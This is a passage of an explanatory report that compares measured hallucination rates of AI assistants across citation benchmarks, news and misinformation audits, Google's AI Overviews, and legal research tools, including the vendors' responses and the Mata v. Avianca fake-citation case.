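1. A model extracts single claims from the reply, each with its citation. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions per field and five random claims per reply, which gives at most 1,500 claims in each field.
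2. A model grader searches for evidence in up to five rounds, and rewrites its query when it has not found enough.
3. The software fetches the full text of the most promising sources, including PDF files, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The grader decides whether the cited source is correct and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

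Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the grader reads the whole reply and flags it if the code uses a package, import, function or option that doesn't exist. The programming figures are therefore shares of replies, while the others are shares of claims.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
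| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by 29%, or 15.6 percentage points. Moving from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking without search lowered the average by less, 11 points.

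The benefit was very uneven. Search cut Opus 4.5's errors by about two-thirds in research and medicine but did nothing for its programming, while GPT-5.2 Thinking made half as many programming errors and no fewer legal ones. In two cells of the table the rate even went up. Those increases may be chance. If a third of claims fail, the standard error of a rate measured on 1,500 claims is

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 1,500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

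and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 1.7 points. GPT-5.2 Thinking's increase of 2.1 points in law is not much larger than that. The same goes for Opus 4.5's increase of 3.3 points in programming, where the sample was only 600 replies and the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points.

Search may have helped less with law because the models' training data already covered more of it. General rules of evidence appear in many textbooks, whereas the details of a paper with ten citations may appear only in the paper itself. Reasoning also mattered more than search for GPT-5.2's legal answers. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. With search at the default effort, it was 35.6%. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting.

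In the fields with citations, error rates rose as the conversations went on. A model's input includes its own earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. A user who asks follow-up questions to check an answer may therefore get the same incorrect reference again. In programming, error rates fell, because those conversations tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

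### How far to trust these rates

This test covers only claims with citations and counts a claim as a hallucination when the cited source doesn't support it, so a hallucination rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. A true statement attached to the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors as a separate kind of failure, so they don't count a false statement copied accurately from a bad web page.

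To check the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was correct, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. For Opus 4.5 with search, the grader's rate of unsupported content in research answers was 29.5%. If the grader differs from careful readers on about 12 claims in 100, always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, and even 42% would be far below the 83.9% without search.

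Fan and colleagues tested only two models with search. They left out Gemini with search because Google's search tool returned links that the grader couldn't open, and the open-weight models because their APIs had no built-in search. Both tested models date from late 2025. Leading models have since given considerably fewer wrong answers from memory on AA-Omniscience, so newer models may well do better in the test with search too.

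### Conflicting pages and harder searches

*SealQA* (2025) tests whether a model can choose between sources, whereas HalluHard mostly tests whether it sticks to them. SealQA's questions are factual, but the web results for them may be conflicting, noisy or irrelevant. The benchmark has three parts: Seal-0, with questions that leading models fail to answer correctly; Seal-Hard, a wider set of difficult questions; and LongSeal, in which the model has to find the relevant document among many distracting ones.

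Leading models, including agents with search tools, did poorly on these questions in 2025, and noisy search results easily misled them. Giving them more computation while they answered often did not reliably help. This makes sense if the problem is the evidence, because a model that reasons longer from a misleading page can still reach a wrong answer, with a better argument for it.

A year later, scores were still low. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, had these for Seal-0 in May 2026:

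| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argus-35B-A3B, parallel agents | 56.2% |
| Argus-35B-A3B, single agent | 53.2% |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% |

The numbers in the Argus and Qwen model names are their sizes in billions of parameters. The larger Qwen model is more than ten times the size of the smaller one but scored less than four points higher. Argus, which is the same size as the smaller Qwen model, beat both Qwen models and Claude. In this test, how a system searches and compares what it finds seems to matter at least as much as the model's size. These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use because the benchmark's makers picked the Seal-0 questions for being ones that leading models failed.

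Models scored higher on Google's search test, one of four parts of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The other three test answering from memory, from a supplied document and about images. In the search test, models have to find information through a search API. The December 2025 scores were 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.7% for GPT-5, 75.3% for Grok 4 and 63.9% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of questions without a correct answer fell by more than half, from 36.1% to 16.2%.

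Google wrote this test and made the model that scored highest on it. As a safeguard, Google DeepMind (2025) gave the private half of the questions to Kaggle, a data science platform that Google also owns, and Kaggle runs the models itself. Keeping questions private makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but it doesn't remove Google's influence over what kinds of question the test includes. Gemini 3 Pro's score means it gave at most 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, and fewer if it declined to answer some.

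### Where errors enter

A search assistant that answers without searching is in much the same position as a model with no search access. Hugging Face's *LLM Hallucinations*, an informal experiment, generated 20 questions about each of several US Supreme Court cases from 2025 and gave them to a range of models with and without live search. Without search results, every model tested gave false facts "100% of the time". Another language model checked the answers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

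Models probably misjudge whether to search most often on subjects they half know. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models guessed more often about the real ones and abstained more often about the invented ones. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a model more likely to guess. The same traces could also make a model less likely to search, although this experiment didn't test that.

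A poor query can make a correct statement look false. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem with their own grader, which also searches the web. When they searched for single function calls from a program, the search could wrongly return "not found" because the program had defined the function a few lines earlier and the query left that definition out. They therefore judged programming answers whole. An assistant that shortens a user's long question to a few search terms can lose context in the same way.

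Even a good query may bring up a bad source. SealQA's results show how often this leads to a wrong answer when pages disagree. Citations and faithful copying don't prevent these errors, because the model may report exactly what the page contains. The advice to put glue in pizza was an error of this kind, since it came from an old joke on the forum site Reddit.

Once a system has found a page, its accuracy depends heavily on how much of the page it reads. Fan and colleagues compared their grader with an older one called SAFE, which uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays. SAFE agreed with human readers on 81.8% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, about six percentage points less than the new grader. The new grader's more flexible searching may explain part of that gap, but a two-line extract is also unlikely to include evidence from a table or footnote.

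Models can also misread a document they are given in full. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that supplies the document, lower than its score on the search part. Vectara had found errors in 13.6% of the same model's summaries. The two figures don't conflict, because the tasks and graders differ. Both tests gave the model the right text, so better search would not have prevented those errors.

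The most common failure in HalluHard was attributing details to a real source that doesn't contain them. Subtracting the benchmark's figure for bad references in the research field from its figure for all hallucinations in that field gives the frequency of this failure.

| Per 100 research claims | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
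| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, that was almost the only improvement. With or without search, nearly half of its claims cited a real and correct paper that didn't support them. For Opus 4.5, search cut the share of such claims by half.

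One reason for these errors is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model that has only the title and perhaps the abstract may fill in the methods and results from memory or by guessing. The grader could open the file and see that those details weren't there. Fan and colleagues also noticed that GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, and they think this likely explains the difference between the two models. If so, part of Claude's lead came from citing pages that are easier to read, though a specialist might have preferred the original paper. Developers can fix the PDF problem with ordinary engineering, so some of these errors could disappear without any change to the model.

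A reader who only checks that a link works will miss this kind of error, in which the cited source is real but contradicts the claim. One model in the study cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", while the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The grader can't tell whether the model misread the paper or made up a plausible description without reading it. When a model can't search, users can catch many hallucinations by finding that a reference doesn't exist, whereas with search they more often have to open the source and read the relevant passage.

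### How much search helps, by type of question

Search works best on short questions with one settled answer that some web page states plainly. Without search, even Gemini 3 Pro got only 71% of SimpleQA right. With search, GPT-5 Thinking reached 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the test's questions or answers contain mistakes, so there is little room for improvement. Search also works well for long answers on well-documented topics. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 Thinking on biographies, the error rate was 3.7% with browsing disabled and 1.0% with it enabled.

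The remaining errors are concentrated in questions that require using several sources, judging between conflicting pages, or finding details deep in a specialist document. People are also most likely to want a research assistant for these questions, since they could answer many of the simple ones with an ordinary search engine.

Whether some of the old forecasts came true therefore depends on the test. Suleyman meant a 20% error rate by "largely eliminated by 2025", if Marcus reported him correctly. The table applies that threshold to models released in 2025, all with search.

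| Test and model | Share that failed | Under 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 Thinking | 4.9% of questions | Yes |
| FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.2% of questions | Yes |
| FACTS search test, GPT-5 | 22.3% of questions | No |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2%, averaged over four fields | No |
| HalluHard, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 38.2%, averaged over four fields | No |

The first three rows count any abstentions as failures, so the rates of wrong answers may be lower than shown. GPT-5 might pass on the FACTS test if it declined at least a few questions. Neither model comes close to passing on HalluHard. With search, Suleyman's forecast holds for some tests of short factual questions but fails for long specialist answers with citations.

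## Audits of AI assistants and search summaries on news and everyday questions

Most people who use an AI assistant type a question into the free version, or read the summary that Google places above its links, without choosing the model, reasoning effort or search settings. Auditors test products as the public finds them, so they can catch faults that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a dead link, an out-of-date article that the search ranked first, or a product that does worse in Russian than in English. But when an audit's error rate changes, the cause may be the model, the search engine, that month's news or the auditors' choice of questions.

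### The EBU and BBC study

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters, led the work with the BBC. They chose the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", without regard to difficulty. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

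According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. On each point they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

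The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That figure includes answers whose only fault was a missing or irrelevant source, although DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that the assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
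|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the headline figure, which averages about 34% for the other three assistants. All four had similar error rates on accuracy, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini was much worse at showing where its information came from.

The 20% for accuracy is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate, and it happens to equal the threshold Marcus attributed to Suleyman. Many of the errors were outdated facts rather than inventions. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, weeks after Leo XIV succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. A benchmark with fixed answers would be unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because the correct answer had changed that month.

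The rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably hides some progress. But the second set of questions included fewer stories that were still developing, which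 may exaggerate the progress.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one product over another, but they could still have been too harsh on AI in general. Project teams did recheck every significant issue that a journalist had recorded, which should have removed some false alarms.

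The EBU wants to repeat such evaluations regularly but acknowledges that they take journalists a great deal of work. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures in appeals to policymakers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in an international survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

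### Finding the source of a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Its researchers took an excerpt from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. They checked the 1,600 responses by hand for the correct article, publisher and link.

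The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, found that AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

These rates don't show how often the tools misinform people about the news. Few users paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, as the researchers acknowledged, and the marking was strict: an answer with the right article and publisher but the wrong link counted as partially incorrect. Links still matter because readers use them to check citations, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool can't be expected to find an article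 it has no access to, but its answer can state that the article wasn't found.

The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined fewer queries. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the researchers, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners "to improve in-line citation accuracy", and Microsoft said it respected publishers' instructions to crawlers.

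### NewsGuard's audits and the loss of refusals

NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had forecast that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. The company audits chatbots by testing them with false claims that are spreading online. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or give no response. NewsGuard reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024.

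NewsGuard explained the rise as a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots used to decline some questions about recent events, but as they gained live web search, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. According to NewsGuard, they now treat unreliable pages as credible and repeat falsehoods that propagandists, including Russian operations, have planted online.

Readers can check this explanation against the published figures, especially if they also use those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covers 11 chatbots. The August debunk rates in the table are calculated by subtraction.

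| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| No response | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| False claims over attempted answers | 26% | 21% | 35% |

The share of responses that debunked false claims also rose over the year, from 51% to 65%. When chatbots stopped declining to answer, they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. The "fail rate" in NewsGuard's monthly reports, which counts both false claims and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse overall depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer.

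Fewer refusals can explain only part of the rise in falsehoods. If the chatbots had answered every question in August 2025 as accurately as they answered the ones they attempted a year earlier, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time, not 35%. The July figures fit NewsGuard's explanation even less well. Most refusals had disappeared by then, but the false-claim rate was only two points higher than in August 2024. It then rose 15 points in a month, while non-responses fell by five points.

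Perplexity had offered web search since its launch and, as The Decoder reported, debunked every claim it was tested on in August 2024. A year later it repeated false claims in 46% of its answers, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). Neither the addition of web search nor a drop in refusals can explain this decline, so it must have another cause, such as worse sources, a change in the product or a harder set of claims.

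The choice of claims could explain much of the change in NewsGuard's rates, because it tests so few. It used ten in January 2026, so a single claim that fools every chatbot would add ten points to the overall rate. The results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Gemini's 16.67% and Claude's 10% in August 2025 would fit five and three answers out of 30.

Claims are also harder to check in some months. NewsGuard (2025) attributed a fail rate of 40% in June 2025 partly to events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false stories spread before accurate reporting was available. Good sources may also be scarcer in some languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, although those rates combine falsehoods and refusals.

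The EBU and BBC study is a small counterexample to the idea that fewer refusals mean more errors. In the BBC's comparison, refusals fell from 13 to one, and 12 of the original 13 came from Gemini, yet Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%. The Tow Center's results are better evidence for the tradeoff, because its researchers gave the free and paid tools the same excerpts, and the tools that declined less made more mistakes. Tools that answer more questions do get some of the additional ones wrong, but that doesn't explain why the rate NewsGuard measured nearly doubled.

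### False claims in 2026

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found a lower false-claim rate, just over 28% across 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same products again in May, but its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) reports no overall rate.

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a test of chatbots that also covered ordinary search. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only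 if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI repeated a fabricated magazine report and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it never challenged the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Even against that lenient standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most.

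This is close to the side-by-side test needed to assess Suleyman's 2025 forecast that AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine, and its results support the forecast on questions about state propaganda. But it compares pages of results rather than what people believe after reading them, and it provides little evidence on other topics.

NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates similar to those of search engines, though such sites appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successes. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own work AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That would explain why error rates change with the month's stories. But scarcity isn't the whole explanation, because Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation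 from several models both before and after it published its corrections.

A Google spokesperson objected to NPR's method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The second objection is a fair one against treating the failure rate as an error rate for everyday searches, but it doesn't affect the comparison with search engines, which were given the same questions.

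### Google's AI Overviews

Three audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 found very different error rates. For *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested the summaries on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It ran the test in October, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, a gain too large to be explained by chance with so many questions.

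The links got worse at the same time. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of answers that were both correct and verifiable:

October: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The Decoder pointed out that SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, which raises the error rate, and that OpenAI designed it for models without internet access. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's report, gives the audit's most quoted figure, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. A further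 weakness is that this calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported, because the claim didn't appear in any cited page (7.0%), a cited page contradicted it (2.7%), or the cited pages disagreed with each other (1.4%). Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

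The 11% rate of unsupported claims is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed before the researchers saved the page, which produced false alarms. Readers see whole summaries, though, and 58.1% of those contained at least one unsupported claim. The errors cluster in some summaries, since independent errors would have put that figure at 78%, given an average of 13 claims per summary.

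In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University looked only at health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin from 45% to 69%.

Their accuracy results depend on the check used, because a grader finds more mistakes when told what to look for. Of the 861 summaries checked against doctors' general criterion, that an answer contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 summaries, doctors had named in advance a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, and 22.2% of those summaries made such a claim.

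Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training data, or that the system may add citations after writing the answer. In either case, a supporting link is weak evidence that the medical advice is complete and correct.

| Audit | Questions | Error | Rate |
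|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | SimpleQA | Wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Cited statement that the cited pages don't support | About 43% of statements checked |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions with a named error to avoid | Summary makes that error | 22% of summaries |

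### Comparing audits over time

The two studies can't show whether AI Overviews got better or worse between April and September 2026, even though the later rate of unsupported statements is four times as high. The gap looks even larger within health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims. But their health results come from 74 summaries of trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail. The grading also differed, as Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier that was stricter than human readers and had to correct for it. Google may also have changed the product in those five months.

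Oumi's two rounds are easier to compare because they used the same questions. News auditors can't reuse questions for long, since one about the current Pope or last month's false rumour soon becomes too easy or irrelevant. NewsGuard therefore has to find new claims, and each change can affect the rate. The products also change quickly. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the EBU collected its answers and on GPT-5 by the time the EBU published them.

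Companies can also fix the specific answers an auditor reports. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. An auditor who reused those questions would find fewer errors even if Bing and Google still made the same mistakes on similar questions.

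## Legal research tools, court filings and regulators' cases

Few companies have promised as much about hallucination as LexisNexis and its rival Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested both companies' research tools in the spring of 2024 and published the final version of their study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

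### 202 legal questions

The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before running the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on a place or time, such as a point on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, like who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, for example that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

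Graders with legal training read every answer. They marked an answer "incorrect" if it contained any false information, and "misgrounded" if it was correct but its cited sources did not support its main statements. Both count as hallucinations. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, an answer of "no" is incorrect. An answer of "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. A "yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal, and neither counts as a hallucination. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, gave the same final label as the original graders to 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

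| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to documents, so retrieval probably helped, but none had a rate close to zero.

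Longer answers explain part of Westlaw's higher rate. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors are spread evenly through the text, a Lexis+ AI answer stretched to 350 words would contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 26%

Length would then account for roughly half of the gap between 17% and 33%.

Many of the errors involved real cases. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and supported this by citing the case that overruled it. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. That citation would count as "hallucination-free" under LexisNexis's definition because the case exists.

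The two main tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant document but misinterpreted it, which a better search engine would not have prevented.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a library of guides and checklists. Critics called the comparison unfair. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the company's promise of "nearly zero" hallucinations was about the tool the researchers had not tested. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw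 product management, had made that promise in a LawNext podcast interview, and in context he was talking about made-up cases and statutes. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put one of the study's example questions to the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer where Ask Practical Law AI had failed.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, which was supposed to improve on the company's earlier result but did worse. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

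In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, which leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford study found a higher error rate partly because it included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. The study's breakdown doesn't support this very well. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, the most unusual of the four groups, and hallucination rates stayed high on general research questions. Dahn's post also includes no questions or graded answers that an outsider could check. The product's home page warned of occasional errors from the start.

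Jeff Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis, told LawSites that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate and that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. He said the company's promise covered linked citations, and that a missing link meant that the software could not validate the citation. He added that LexisNexis had upgraded the product in late April, after the tests. By June, LexisNexis (2024) was still quoting the study's finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated "more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI".

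Magesh and colleagues say their rates are not estimates for all legal queries, because they chose hard questions and only the vendors know what customers ask. Hard but realistic questions are enough to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, which was their aim. A law firm deciding how much checking to budget for would need the vendors' data.

Law firms have struggled to produce that data themselves. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the large firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing "hard metrics", because checking the answers took so much work.

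### Tests since 2024

The best later test covered different products. In July 2025, for its *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions supplied by law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which tool had produced them. The specialist tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Overall scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction's law.

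A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Their overall score, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, was 69%, against 74% to 78% for the AI products. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points partly because they write shorter answers. Still, a tool's error rate means little to a law firm without the rate for the person who would otherwise do the work, and the Stanford study had no such comparison.

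These scores can't be compared with the 65% and 42% from 2024 to measure progress. Vals AI gave partial credit, told each product which jurisdiction to search, and allowed vendors to withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Because vendors could see their scores before deciding whether to appear, the published average probably overstates the industry's performance.

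With so little newer evidence, people still cite the 2024 figures as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that retrieval-based legal tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, although the companies have since rebuilt their products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of this research, describes each study as a snapshot of particular tools and tasks in a field that changes faster than researchers can test it.

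Misgrounding seems to persist. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one defender complained that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that does not mention one. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that when the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily.

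### Charlotin's database of court decisions

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected similar cases from around the world.

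In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, usually fake citations. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

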